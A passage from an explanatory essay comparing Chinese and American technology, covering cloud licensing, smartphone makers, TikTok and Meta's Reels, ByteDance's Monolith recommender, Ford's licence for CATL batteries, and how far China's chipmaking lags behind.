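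Chinese businesses have several reasons to spend less on such software. Office workers and programmers cost less than in the United States, so a program that saves their time is worth less, and a large firm can afford to have its own staff write one. Many state-owned companies want their systems on their own premises. Small firms got used to pirated software, and then Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance began giving away office apps to win users. That leaves the cloud companies competing hard over servers. Alibaba cut some prices by up to half in 2023 and cut prices again in 2024. Its competitors include Huawei, Tencent and the state-owned telephone companies, which may care less about profit.

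Alibaba has found it hard to make up for this abroad. Third Way ranked it first in China but far behind AWS internationally, despite its data centres in the United States, Britain and Germany and its heavy investment in Southeast Asia. Some of its foreign business came from Chinese companies expanding overseas, and it can lose those customers for political reasons. In 2021 Alibaba said a large internet customer had stopped using its cloud outside China for reasons unrelated to the product. The press identified the customer as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which was under pressure from Washington over its ties to China.

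A company needs a telecommunications licence to run a cloud in China, and the government has generally refused to give one to foreign-owned firms. American providers therefore license their technology to a Chinese partner, which operates the service and signs the contracts with customers. Sinnet runs Amazon Web Services (AWS) in Beijing and NWCD runs it in Ningxia, while 21Vianet runs Microsoft's cloud. In 2017 Amazon sold Sinnet some of its equipment in Beijing to comply with the law. AWS customers from elsewhere need a separate account for China. The government began relaxing limits on foreign ownership of data centres in 2024, but only in a pilot scheme covering parts of Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hainan. By contrast, Alibaba did not need an American partner when it opened its first data centre in Silicon Valley in 2015.

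The partner rule helps explain why Chinese firms lead at home, just as censorship helps explain their lead in search. The rule should also have made it easier for them to charge more, because it kept out Amazon and Microsoft. Weak demand for software and competition among the Chinese firms are therefore better explanations for their low profits.

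## Apple, Xiaomi and Huawei in smartphones

Apple announced the iPhone in January 2007 and began selling it that June. It was the first widely sold phone controlled almost entirely by touching the screen with fingers. Four days after the announcement, Meizu, a Chinese maker of music players, said it would build a rival. The Meizu M8 looked like an iPhone but ran a modified version of Microsoft's Windows CE on a Samsung processor. It went on general sale in February 2009, 25 months after Apple's announcement, which is about how long Mansfield's averages imply it takes to copy a product that took three years to develop.

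### How the market changed hands

In 2008, Google released Android, an operating system that any manufacturer could use for free, and the Taiwanese company HTC sold the first Android phone that October. Huawei, then known mainly for telephone-network equipment, followed in 2009. Meizu switched to Android with the M9 in January 2011.

Lei Jun, a software entrepreneur, founded Xiaomi in 2010 with partners including Lin Bin, an engineering manager from Google's Chinese office. They first wrote MIUI, a modified version of Android that people could install on other companies' phones, so Xiaomi had users before it sold phones. Xiaomi presented its first phone in August 2011. At 1,999 yuan (about $310), it cost less than half as much as an iPhone 4 in China, yet it had one of the fastest processors from the American company Qualcomm.

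Patrick McGee's *Apple in China* (2025) reports that Chinese brands' share of their home market rose from 10% in 2009 to 35% in 2011 and 74% in 2014. Success abroad came later. Mainland Chinese companies had about 10% of worldwide sales in 2012, when Apple and Samsung together had half, according to the Hinrich Foundation's *China smartphone producers take on the world*. By 2024 the Chinese companies had about 60%, and Apple and Samsung had 18% each. Huawei was the most successful of the Chinese companies until 2020. Xing's *Global Value Chains and the Innovation of the Chinese Mobile Phone Industry* (2020) reports that Huawei had 17% of the world market in the first quarter of 2019, more than Apple, and 34% of the Chinese market.

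The latest Chinese figures come from IDC's *Rising Component Costs Push Smartphone Prices Higher* (2026). The world shares below are calculated from shipment figures in Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3*.

| Company | Share in China, third quarter of 2026 | Share worldwide, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 21.1% | outside the top five |
| Apple | 17.8% | 22% |
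| OPPO | 15.5% | 9% |
| vivo | 15.3% | 8% |
| Xiaomi | 13.8% | 12% |
| Honor | 13.0% | outside the top five |
| Samsung | under 3.5% | 23% |

Chinese makers have recently lost ground worldwide, as Apple and Samsung's combined share rose from about 37% to 45% in a year. The main cause is the price of memory chips, which had risen about 350% since 2025, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). Chinese brands sell more cheap phones, so they must either raise prices for customers who can least afford it or give up their thin profits.

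That profit was small even before memory became expensive. The Hinrich Foundation cites an estimate that in 2023 Apple took 72% of the industry's profit and Samsung 24%, which left 4% for all the Chinese companies combined.

### Ready-made software and processors

In the 1990s a company that wanted to make mobile phones had to develop most of the electronics and software itself, and a few large firms such as Nokia dominated the business. Suppliers gradually made this in-house development unnecessary. In 2001 the French firm Wavecom introduced a module that made it much easier to assemble a working phone, and the Chinese appliance maker TCL used it to enter the market. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, later sold a single chip, with software included, that handled calls, sound and pictures. Many small Chinese firms built cheap phones around it, including imitations of famous brands.

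Qualcomm's processors and Android did the same for smartphones. A manufacturer could take the operating system from Google, the processor from Qualcomm and the cameras from Sony, hire a factory to assemble the phones, and concentrate on appearance, price and marketing. Xing reports that Xiaomi and OPPO used Qualcomm's processors in about 70% of their phones. By 2013, more than 380 firms were making smartphones in China.

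Android was finished code, unlike the designs in Google's cloud papers. Google could afford to give it away because the company earned money when people searched and saw advertisements on their phones. It kept its own apps, including Maps and the Play app store, under a separate licence. Chinese makers did not need that licence at home, where the authorities blocked most of Google's services, but they needed it to sell phones in Europe or India.

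Android cannot explain why Chinese companies did better than HTC, LG and Sony, which also used it and together had 12.5% of the world market in 2012. The Hinrich Foundation argues that once everyone could buy the same software and chips, manufacturing cost decided who won. Chinese makers also had a very large home market and government help, and were willing to sell at little or no profit. Xing adds that they looked for customers in smaller cities, which foreign brands had neglected, and offered features such as room for two SIM cards.

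### What Apple taught its suppliers

Apple has other companies assemble its phones, mostly in China, but it is closely involved in working out how to make them. McGee, a *Financial Times* journalist, described an early case in WBUR's *Did Apple empower China?* (2025). The iPhone that Steve Jobs showed in January 2007 had a plastic screen, and the keys in his pocket scratched it. Apple decided to switch to glass from the American company Corning, and had six months to work out how to cut, shape and harden it in large numbers. Apple engineers slept for weeks in the Shenzhen factory of a company called Lens, where they developed the process with the factory's staff.

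Apple often redesigned its phones to eliminate a part, which could bankrupt a supplier that had invested heavily to make it. It therefore told suppliers to get no more than half of their business from Apple. As a result, suppliers that Apple had trained also worked for its competitors. Lens, for example, used what it had learned from Apple to make glass for Xiaomi and Huawei.

McGee reports that Apple was investing $55 billion a year in China by 2015, a figure from internal documents, according to Washington Free Beacon's *How Apple Turned China Into a Tech Behemoth*. He also reports that Apple has trained at least 28 million workers since 2008, more than the labour force of California.

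The $55 billion cannot have gone mostly on machinery, because the equipment Apple had placed in suppliers' factories came to $18 billion by 2018, according to a passage from the book quoted by Mal Warwick on Books. Much of the rest probably went on running costs such as wages. The 28 million is Apple's own estimate, and McGee wrote in an article carried by the speakers' agency WWSG that the "vast bulk" of these workers, not all of them, were in China. Apple has since raised the number to 30 million across its whole supply chain, Taiwan News reported. Apple says in its supplier reports that these people received training in their rights at work, so many of them may have learned no engineering.

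According to iDownloadBlog, Apple told *Vanity Fair* that the book was "full of inaccuracies". 9to5Mac's *‘Apple in China’ book argues that the iPhone could be killed overnight* reports that Apple also complained that McGee had not checked his facts properly. Others accept that Apple passed on knowledge but disagree about who received it. The journalist Liang-rong Chen argues in *Did Tim Cook Create China’s Manufacturing Dominance?* that Apple invested mainly in Taiwanese suppliers and that China's strongest technology companies grew out of Shenzhen's own phone industry. Venugopalan and Miller (2025) found in *Apple's Supply Chain* that Chinese-owned firms generally do only the lower-value work. Japanese, Taiwanese and American companies own many of the factories in China that make the more valuable components.

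The timing supports Chen, at least for the early years. When Xing and a colleague analysed the iPhone 3G, they counted only final assembly as a Chinese contribution. Foxconn, a Taiwanese company, did that work, which was worth $6.50 a phone, or 3.6% of the manufacturing cost. They missed Lens's work, but even in 2014 only 14 of the 198 companies in Apple's supply chain were Chinese, and by then Chinese brands already had three-quarters of their home market.

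Apple's training more likely helped Chinese phones become good enough to compete with expensive ones. Chinese companies supplied battery packs, speakers, camera modules, glass and steel frames for the 2017 iPhone X, and China's contribution had risen to $104 of the phone's $409 manufacturing cost. An Apple executive said in 2023 that Chinese-developed machines accounted for about 75% of spending on smart manufacturing equipment in Apple's supply chains, according to China Daily's *Apple supply chains use more Chinese-developed equipment*.

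*How do Multinationals Impact China's Technology?* (Ma and Zhang, 2025) roughly estimates, using a model and patent data from all industries, that China would own 30% fewer ideas if multinationals had not produced there and passed on knowledge. The combined effect of all foreign firms is therefore large, but it leaves most of China's technology to be explained by something else.

McGee also argues that Apple's dependence on Chinese factories and customers has let the Chinese state "capture" it. The Internet Governance Project's *A review of Apple in China* (2025) rejects this, arguing that Beijing makes much the same demands of every company. But the reviewer agrees with McGee about the transfer of knowledge, which is the part of his argument that bears on convergence.

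### The layers of a phone

How Chinese firms compare with American ones differs from one layer of a phone to the next.

| Layer | Chinese firms compared with American ones |
|---|---|
| Assembly | Ahead |
| Components | Ahead in screens, batteries and camera modules; behind in memory and some radio chips |
| Design | Level overall, and first with several hardware features |
| Operating system | A strong competitor in China, far behind elsewhere |
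| App store | Self-sufficient in China, far behind elsewhere |
| Processor | Close in design, behind in manufacturing |

American firms left smartphone assembly to Asian contractors long ago, so there is little US assembly to compare with China's. China leads other countries, but its lead has shrunk. The Hinrich Foundation cites one estimate that China's share of the world's smartphone assembly fell from 80% in 2020 to around 50% in 2023 as companies moved production to places such as India.

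Xing's analysis of components shows that Chinese brands relied mostly on foreign suppliers at the height of their growth. Foreign companies accounted for 83% of the cost of making OPPO's R11s and 85% for Xiaomi's Mix 2, both from 2017. For Huawei's P30 Pro of 2019, the foreign share was lower, at 62%, because Huawei had designed the processor itself and bought the screen from BOE, a Chinese company. American firms supplied 39% of the Mix 2 by value but only 19% of the R11s, less than half of what South Korean firms supplied of that phone. If China had caught up only with the United States, its phone makers would still have needed Samsung's screens and memory.

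How far app stores have converged depends heavily on where the customer lives. Google's Play store does not operate in China, so Xiaomi, OPPO, vivo and Huawei each run their own. Many Chinese users also bypass app stores by opening small programs inside WeChat, which has offered them since 2017. Outside China most people expect Google's store and apps, and every large Chinese maker except Huawei supplies them under licence.

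Xiaomi announced its own processor design, the XRING O1, in May 2025. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made it with a 3-nanometre process that Apple had first used in a phone 20 months earlier. Xiaomi still had to buy the modem, the chip that connects a phone to the mobile network, from MediaTek. Huawei is stronger in modems. It was selling phones with its own 5G modem in 2019, whereas Apple, which had relied on Qualcomm and Intel, did not sell a phone with its own modem until February 2025.

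### Features that Chinese makers sold first

OPPO introduced very fast charging with the Find 7 in March 2014. It said the phone could charge from empty to 75% in half an hour. No iPhone could reach even 50% in that time until the iPhone 8, three and a half years later. According to Xing, OPPO developed the system after working closely with two American companies, Qualcomm and Texas Instruments, the latter of which supplied the power chips. Qualcomm regularly invited Chinese phone makers' research teams to its headquarters to develop products. By 2023 realme, a brand in the same group as OPPO, was selling a phone that charged fully in about ten minutes.

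In January 2018 vivo sold the first phone with a fingerprint reader under the screen. The sensor came from Synaptics, a Californian company.

The first folding phone on sale was the FlexPai, which the Shenzhen start-up Royole announced in October 2018. Samsung's Galaxy Fold came out in September 2019 and Huawei's Mate X two months later. Google sold its first folding phone in June 2023, and Apple introduced its own, the iPhone Duo, in September 2026. American companies trailed the FlexPai by more than four years counting Google, and by almost eight counting only Apple. Huawei had already gone further in September 2024 with the Mate XT, which folds twice.

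Unlike Meizu's, these lags are not a measure of ability. Apple probably could have sold a folding phone years earlier, but early models were fragile and expensive, and being first did little for Royole, which went bankrupt in 2024. Chinese makers had more reason to experiment because they all used Android and similar processors, so unusual hardware was one of the few ways to stand out.

The two sides made some advances in parallel. On 2 September 2017, Huawei announced a phone processor with a dedicated section for AI calculations, and Apple announced one ten days later. Designing such a chip takes far longer than that, so neither company could have copied the other, though TSMC manufactured both chips.

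### Huawei after the blacklist

In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on its Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to supply it. Google could no longer license its apps for new Huawei phones. That hurt Huawei in Europe, but Chinese customers had never had those apps. Many of them bought Huawei phones partly out of patriotism, and Huawei's worldwide shipments rose from 206 million in 2018 to 240 million in 2019. In the second quarter of 2020 it briefly sold more phones than any other company.

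During 2020 the US government extended the rules to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology, and TSMC stopped supplying it that September. Huawei drew down its stockpile of processors. In November 2020 it sold Honor, its cheaper brand, so that Honor could buy parts freely again. Revenue from Huawei's consumer business fell by half in 2021, and the company shipped only about 35 million phones. Its world market share fell from a peak of about 20% to almost zero. The sale of Honor accounted for less than half of this drop.

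The earlier case of ZTE, another Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, shows what could have happened to a weaker company. In April 2018 Washington barred American firms from supplying ZTE because ZTE had broken the terms of a settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE had no substitute for Qualcomm's processors, and within weeks it announced that its main operations had stopped. They resumed only after Washington lifted the ban in July.

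Huawei had been preparing replacements. It presented its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in August 2019, at first for televisions, and brought it to phones in June 2021. The early phone versions still used Android's open-source code and ran Android apps. Huawei launched the first version that did neither in October 2024, so developers had to rewrite their apps for it. Chinese developers had good reason to do so because Huawei had many customers in China, but foreign developers had much less.

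On 29 August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro without advance publicity, while the American commerce secretary was visiting China. The phone had 5G and a new Huawei processor, which a Chinese factory had made despite the export controls. TSMC had made its last deliveries to Huawei almost three years earlier. In between, Huawei had sold phones with Qualcomm processors, but its suppliers' American licences covered only 4G versions.

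By the third quarter of 2026 Huawei was the largest smartphone company in China again. Its shipments there grew 17.3% from a year earlier in a market that shrank 15.4%, and no other leading company grew. Together, Huawei and Honor had 34.1% of Chinese sales, about the same as the 34% they had as one company in early 2019. The two figures come from different research firms and different times of year, but Huawei's position at home appears to have suffered no lasting damage.

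The damage to Huawei's business abroad has lasted. Huawei sold about 12 million phones in China that quarter, just under 5% of the world market. Its worldwide share, including foreign sales, was still below vivo's 8%. Other Chinese brands won many of its former customers in Europe and elsewhere because they could still offer Google's apps.

Government policy also helped Huawei recover. The Hinrich Foundation notes that the Chinese government supported Huawei's work on chips and software, and that from 2025 national subsidies for phone buyers excluded most Apple products. Few companies could have survived long enough to recover, but Huawei had income from network equipment, years of experience designing processors, and a home market where losing Google's apps made no difference. Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo sell a far larger share of their phones abroad and depend more on American suppliers, so the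 same restrictions would probably hurt them more.

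## Short video, where American firms followed a Chinese one

Meta and Google spent years copying TikTok, an app from the Beijing company ByteDance. Short video is therefore the clearest exception to the idea that technology flows only from the United States to China, though a partial one, because an American company had released a popular short-video app before TikTok existed.

In January 2013, Twitter launched Vine, an app for sharing looping videos of up to six seconds. Sippey (2013), who announced the app for Twitter, compared the videos' brevity to that of tweets. Vine had more than 40 million registered users by the end of the year, according to EBSCO's *Vine (service)*, but Twitter never made much money from it and closed it in January 2017.

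Alex Zhu and Luyu Yang founded Musical.ly in Shanghai in 2014. Its users filmed themselves miming to short clips of songs, and it succeeded mainly among teenagers in America and Europe. ByteDance, which already had a popular news app, launched Douyin in China in September 2016, 44 months after Vine, and followed it with an international version, TikTok. Douyin closely resembled Musical.ly, so ByteDance was at first a fast follower of another Chinese company.

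It is unclear how much either company took from Vine. Kuaishou, also in Beijing, started in 2011 with an app for making animated pictures and moved into short video at about the same time as Twitter, so companies in the two countries may have come up with the basic idea independently.

ByteDance bought Musical.ly in November 2017. Tubefilter's *Bytedance Nixes Musical.ly Brand As Short-Form Video Site Merges Into Sister Platform* (2018) put the price at $800 million, and other reports put it at $1 billion. In August 2018 ByteDance merged the app into TikTok and automatically transferred every account and video. TikTok (2018) announced that Musical.ly had just reached 100 million monthly users. TikTok therefore started in the United States with Musical.ly's existing audience.

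### How long the American firms took

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, released a similar app called Lasso in November 2018. Its Instagram app introduced Reels in Brazil in November 2019 and in the United States in August 2020. Google's YouTube began testing Shorts in India in September 2020 and brought it to the United States in March 2021.

| American product | Lag behind Douyin in China | Lag behind TikTok in the United States |
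|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 26 months | 3 months |
| Reels, Brazil | 38 months | 15 months |
| Reels, United States | 47 months | 24 months |
| Shorts, India | 48 months | 25 months |
| Shorts, United States | 54 months | 31 months |

American companies were slow even though they had noticed short video early. Musical.ly was popular with American teenagers before ByteDance bought it, and BuzzFeed News later reported that Facebook had tried to buy it in 2016. The app itself was not hard to build, since Facebook released Lasso only three months after TikTok arrived. But few people used Lasso, and Facebook closed it in July 2020. Fortune (2020) reported that TikTok's chief executive, Kevin Mayer, said that month that Lasso had "failed quickly". It was harder to choose the right videos for each person and to have enough good ones to choose from.

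### How TikTok chooses videos

A traditional social network mostly shows people posts from friends and accounts they follow. TikTok's main page, For You, shows one full-screen video at a time, usually from a stranger, chosen by software that predicts what the user will most want to see next. A new user therefore needs no friends on the app. This took away much of Facebook's advantage, which was that everyone's friends were already there.

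Showing one video at a time also makes it easier to learn what people like. The user either watches to the end or swipes to the next video, and either reaction clearly applies to that video. When several posts share the screen, the app can't reliably detect which one the user looked at. Someone who watches 15-second videos for ten minutes reacts to about 40 of them, even without pressing "like". TikTok said in 2020 that it treated finishing a longer video as a strong sign of interest.

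*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a ByteDance system that learns from users' reactions within minutes. The system runs in BytePlus Recommend, a service that ByteDance sells to other businesses. The paper gives short video as one use for such a system, but the reactions it mentions are clicks and likes, not watch time. It does not say that TikTok runs on Monolith, though TikTok probably uses something similar.

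Monolith represents each user and each item, such as a video, as a list of numbers called an embedding. A neural network shared by all users combines these embeddings to predict, for example, whether a user will like a video. Training adjusts both the embeddings and the network. The model is usually several terabytes, most of it embeddings.

To save memory, many recommenders use a table with too few places, so some users or videos share an embedding. What the system learns about one user then affects its predictions for another. Monolith gives each user and video its own entry. Every entry has two possible places in the table, and if a new entry needs an occupied place, the old one moves to its other place, pushing out another entry if necessary. Monolith saves memory by ignoring users and videos that have appeared only a few times and deleting those that have been inactive for too long.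 Liu and colleagues tested the effect of sharing on 25 million film ratings. Predictions were consistently worse when about 8% of users and 3% of films lost their separate entries.

Monolith also keeps learning while people use it:

1. It records what a user does and matches this with what it knew about the user and the item when it made the recommendation.
2. The result becomes a training example, which a separate group of machines uses immediately to update its copy of the model.
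3. About once a minute, these machines send the embeddings that have changed to the machines that make recommendations.
4. They send the shared network only once a day, because it changes much more slowly.

Sending only the changes makes this practical. If 100,000 embeddings change in a minute, and each contains 1,024 numbers, the system has to send about 400 megabytes, a tiny fraction of the whole model.

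To measure the value of frequent updates, Liu and colleagues trained a model on five days of public data about which ads people had clicked, then tested it on the next two days. They measured how often the model scored a randomly chosen ad that someone had clicked above one that nobody had, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The model did this about 79.4% of the time without updates, 79.66% with updates every five hours, 79.78% with hourly updates, and 79.80% with half-hourly updates, so hourly updates gave almost all of the benefit.

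In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continuous training improved the same measure by 14–18% on each of seven days. This gain is far larger, but Liu and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the percentages or how out of date the comparison model was. Neither test compared updates every minute with updates every hour. There is good evidence that a recommender should learn from recent behaviour, but only weak evidence that it has to do so within a minute.

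Monolith draws heavily on American work. ByteDance built it on TensorFlow, Google's free machine-learning software, and stores its training data in Hadoop's file system, which follows a design Google published. The paper also cites YouTube's 2016 account of using neural networks to recommend videos. So Google's publications helped ByteDance build the kind of system that YouTube later had to compete with.

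### How Meta copied TikTok

In July 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told employees that China's internet companies had been a "parallel universe", much as Kai-Fu Lee had described them. He said TikTok was the first consumer product from a Chinese internet giant to do well around the world. Newton (2019) published his remarks in *Read the full transcript of Mark Zuckerberg's leaked internal Facebook meetings*. Zuckerberg compared TikTok to Instagram's Explore page, which suggests posts from strangers, but filled with short full-screen videos. He planned to try Lasso first in countries where TikTok was still small, such as Mexico, and to change Instagram as well. He thought Facebook had "time to learn and understand and get ahead of the trend", partly because, he said, many of TikTok's users left once it stopped advertising to them.

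The first version of Reels copied TikTok's format more than its method of finding an audience. It was an editing tool inside Instagram's Stories for making 15-second videos set to music. Streaming Media's *Instagram Takes Aim at TikTok With Reels Launching in Brazil* described the ability to share videos through existing Instagram connections as the biggest difference from TikTok. Robby Stein, Instagram's director of product management, said that TikTok "deserves a ton of credit for popularizing this format", according to The Next Web's *Instagram tries to mimic TikTok with its new ‘Reels’ feature in Brazil* (2019). Before the American launch, Instagram offered to cover popular creators' production costs if they made videos for Reels. Many of these creators reportedly came from TikTok, Fortune (2020) wrote.

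The most detailed evidence is in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), in which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Meta has no monopoly in social media. Judge James Boasberg found that Meta added Reels to Instagram and then Facebook, "copying TikTok to keep users on Meta's apps". Meta had to train and run a large AI model, redesign its video player and help creators make videos. It spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024. Meta had a reason to exaggerate the threat from TikTok, since strong competition helped it win the case. But in 2019, the year before the government sued, Meta was already blaming TikTok for almost a quarter of Instagram's loss of user time.

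By January 2025, Americans spent most of their time on Instagram watching Reels, and Reels was also the most-used part of Facebook. Friends' posts took up only 7% of their time on Instagram and 17% on Facebook. Reels' share of Instagram time had more than tripled in two years, so it must have been below a third at the start of 2023, more than two years after Reels launched in the US. Meta thus took longer to catch up than the gap between launches suggests. YouTube reported that its Shorts player had 6.5 billion daily views worldwide by March 2021, though this doesn't measure time spent watching.

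The copies have not driven TikTok out. EMARKETER's *How TikTok and YouTube helped Meta beat FTC antitrust case* estimated that American adults spent an average of 19 minutes a day on TikTok in 2023 and expected them to spend 18 in 2027. Over the same period, it expected Facebook and Instagram combined to stay at 38 minutes and YouTube to rise from 35 to 44. These figures cover all time spent on the apps, not only short video.

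India's government banned TikTok in June 2020, after a border clash with China, and YouTube chose India for its first test of Shorts 11 weeks later. The U.S. District Court noted that nine months after the ban, Indians were spending 150% more time on Instagram, compared with a rise of about 25% in a weighted average of similar countries. American firms that had followed TikTok gained from its removal, much as Baidu had gained when Google left China.

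TikTok learned from Meta too. It added messaging and encouraged users to import their friends from Facebook and Instagram. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that the two apps had "met in the middle".

### The sale of TikTok's American business

In April 2024 Congress, fearing that China could use TikTok for spying or propaganda, passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell the app's American business by the following January or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law. TikTok went offline for about half a day in January 2025, but President Trump chose not to enforce the ban while officials negotiated a deal.

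ByteDance also needed Beijing's permission to hand over its algorithm as part of the deal. China had added personalised recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports in August 2020, when Trump first tried to force a sale.

The two sides completed the deal on 22 January 2026. The American software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an investor from Abu Dhabi, each took 15% of a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's limit of 20%, and other investors took the rest. The joint venture said it would retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data, keep it in Oracle's cloud and decide which content to allow. ByteDance's side of TikTok kept advertising, marketing and online shopping in the United States.

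Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) noted that the announcement left it unclear who owned the algorithm. A Chinese regulator had said in September 2025 that the deal would include licensing the algorithm. In July 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) concluded that the joint venture operated independently of ByteDance and had revised ByteDance's original algorithm. *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) then lifted the ban on TikTok on federal devices.

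Investors in TikTok's competitors dispute that ByteDance and TikTok's American business are separate. They sued in March 2026, and *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) alleges that the deal lets ByteDance keep a deep "operational relationship" with the American business, including the power to promote propaganda and take users' data. Even by the Justice Department's account, Americans are using a modified version of a Chinese system. The arrangement resembles China's rules for foreign cloud companies, which also make a local partner responsible for running imported technology.

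### Ford's licence for Chinese batteries

American developers have also built on Chinese language models, but batteries are a better example outside software. Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries store less energy for their weight than nickel-based batteries, but are cheaper and last longer. As with short video, much of the early work was American. John Goodenough's group at the University of Texas reported the material's use in batteries in 1997, and A123 Systems, a Massachusetts company, was among the first to sell LFP batteries. A123 went bankrupt in 2012, and the Chinese car-parts maker Wanxiang bought most of its business. Chinese companies, especially CATL and BYD, later made LFP batteries cheap and good enough for ordinary cars.

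In February 2023 Ford announced a $3.5 billion factory in Michigan that would make LFP batteries with technology licensed from CATL. Ford would own the factory, and CATL would supply know-how and services. The survey by Levin and colleagues suggests that buying a CATL battery and taking it apart, which Ford could easily have done, would have taught it little about making millions of them cheaply. Ford cut the planned capacity by more than 40% later that year as demand for electric cars grew more slowly than it had expected.

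Other American companies may find it harder to get such a licence. In July 2025 China added some of the technology for making LFP battery materials to its list of restricted exports, which it had used five years earlier to protect recommendation algorithms.

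## Advanced chips, where catching up has been slow

Ford could license battery technology from a Chinese firm, but export controls rule out a similar deal for the newest chips, and Chinese chipmakers remain years behind. According to the research group Epoch AI, the best AI processor that Huawei will make in 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

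The United States also relies on other countries for advanced chips. Nvidia designs them, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, South Korean firms supply most of the memory, and the most advanced lithography machines come from the Netherlands. China is therefore trying to replace the work of several countries at once.

### How a factory prints a chip

A factory builds a chip in dozens of layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch or fill the areas that the pattern leaves open. The finer the pattern, the more transistors (electronic switches) fit on the chip.

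The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. In a single exposure, the smallest possible distance from one line to the next, called the pitch, is

pitch = λ / (2 × NA)

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the machine can focus. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. They are called immersion machines because they keep water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35 and gives a limit of 71 nanometres. Most extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33, for a limit of 20 nanometres. Factories cannot quite reach either limit in practice.

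Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines. They produce light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, and mirrors direct the light through a vacuum because air and glass absorb it. Two German firms supply the hardest parts. Zeiss makes the mirrors and Trumpf makes the laser. ASML delivered its first research machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV in mass production until 2019. That year the Dutch government, under American pressure, let the licence for a Chinese order lapse, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

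Even with the machines, Chinese chipmakers would need to know how to use them. Making an advanced chip takes many hundreds of steps, and engineers find the right temperatures, gases and timings largely by trial and error. As with batteries, much of this knowledge stays with a factory's staff and suppliers. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, acquired some of it by hiring. Its co-chief executive, Liang Mong-song, was a senior research manager at TSMC and then worked for Samsung before joining SMIC.

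### How SMIC does without EUV

Names such as "7-nanometre" refer to a generation of technology, not necessarily the size of anything on the chip. SMIC began shipping 7-nanometre-class chips in 2022, about four years after TSMC. Its second version went into Huawei's Mate 60 Pro in 2023. The third, called N+3, is in the Kirin 9030, a phone processor that Huawei introduced in late 2025. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) measured the processor's most closely spaced wires at a pitch of 32.5 nanometres.

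That is less than half of what a DUV machine can print in one exposure. SMIC gets there with a technique called self-aligned quadruple patterning, as Notebookcheck explains. In outline:

1. The machine prints lines 130 nanometres apart, which is easy for DUV.
2. The factory coats the lines with a thin film and etches it so that only the film on the two sides of each line is left.
3. It removes the original lines. There are now twice as many lines, 65 nanometres apart.
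4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, which leaves lines 32.5 nanometres apart.
5. Further exposures cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap.

TSMC's first 7-nanometre process also used DUV machines and repeated patterning, so SMIC knew that the method could work. But every extra step takes time and can introduce a defect or leave the patterns slightly misaligned. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months to make from the start of a wafer, compared with about three months for similar TSMC processes. Tom's Hardware reported that an analyst at the teardown firm TechInsights expected N+3 to face "significant yield challenges".

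Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A factory spends about the same on a wafer whether most of its chips work or few do, so half the yield means twice the cost per working chip. If defects land at random, with an average of D per square millimetre, the chance that a piece of silicon of area A escapes all of them is

Y = e^(−D × A)

Manufacturing defects ruin a larger share of large chips than of small ones. SMIC does not publish its yields (the share of chips that work), so Epoch AI assumes a yield of 70% for a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone processor. At the same density of defects, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips would work, and AI processors are often about that size. Huawei's 2025 processor, the Ascend 910C, combined two pieces of about 665 square millimetres, while the Ascend 950 combines two of about 400. On the same assumption, the smaller size would raise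 the yield of each piece from 18% to 35%, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made the change for this reason.

### How far behind each layer is

| Layer | Best Chinese version | Comparable foreign version | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI processors | Huawei's Ascend 950, 2026 | Nvidia's H100, 2022 | about 4 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | CXMT's HBM3, planned for 2026 | SK Hynix's HBM3, 2022 | about 4 years |
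| Manufacturing process | SMIC's N+3, 2025 | TSMC, by 2020 | more than 5 years |
| DUV lithography | Immersion machines on trial in factories, 2026 | ASML, late 2000s | nearly 20 years |
| EUV lithography | Prototypes that have made no chips | ASML, in mass production since 2019 | not yet measurable |
| Software for AI chips | Huawei's CANN | Nvidia's CUDA | years, but nobody has a good measure |

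SMIC has fallen further behind in manufacturing since 2022. Its N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors in a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its next processors. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology, and the firm's measurements show that it falls well short of the 5-nanometre processes that TSMC and Samsung introduced in 2020.

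High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. It matters for AI because even a fast processor sits idle when data arrives too slowly. According to Rhodium Group, South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung have about 85% of the market, and the American firm Micron has the rest. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only two to three years behind in ordinary memory.

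China's lag is much longer in chipmaking machines than in chips. SMIC still prints its chips with ASML's DUV equipment. Foreign firms have about three-quarters of the Chinese market for chipmaking tools, and they also maintain the tools already installed. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing restricted machines in Chinese factories. Without spare parts and maintenance, those machines would gradually fail.

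### China's own lithography machines

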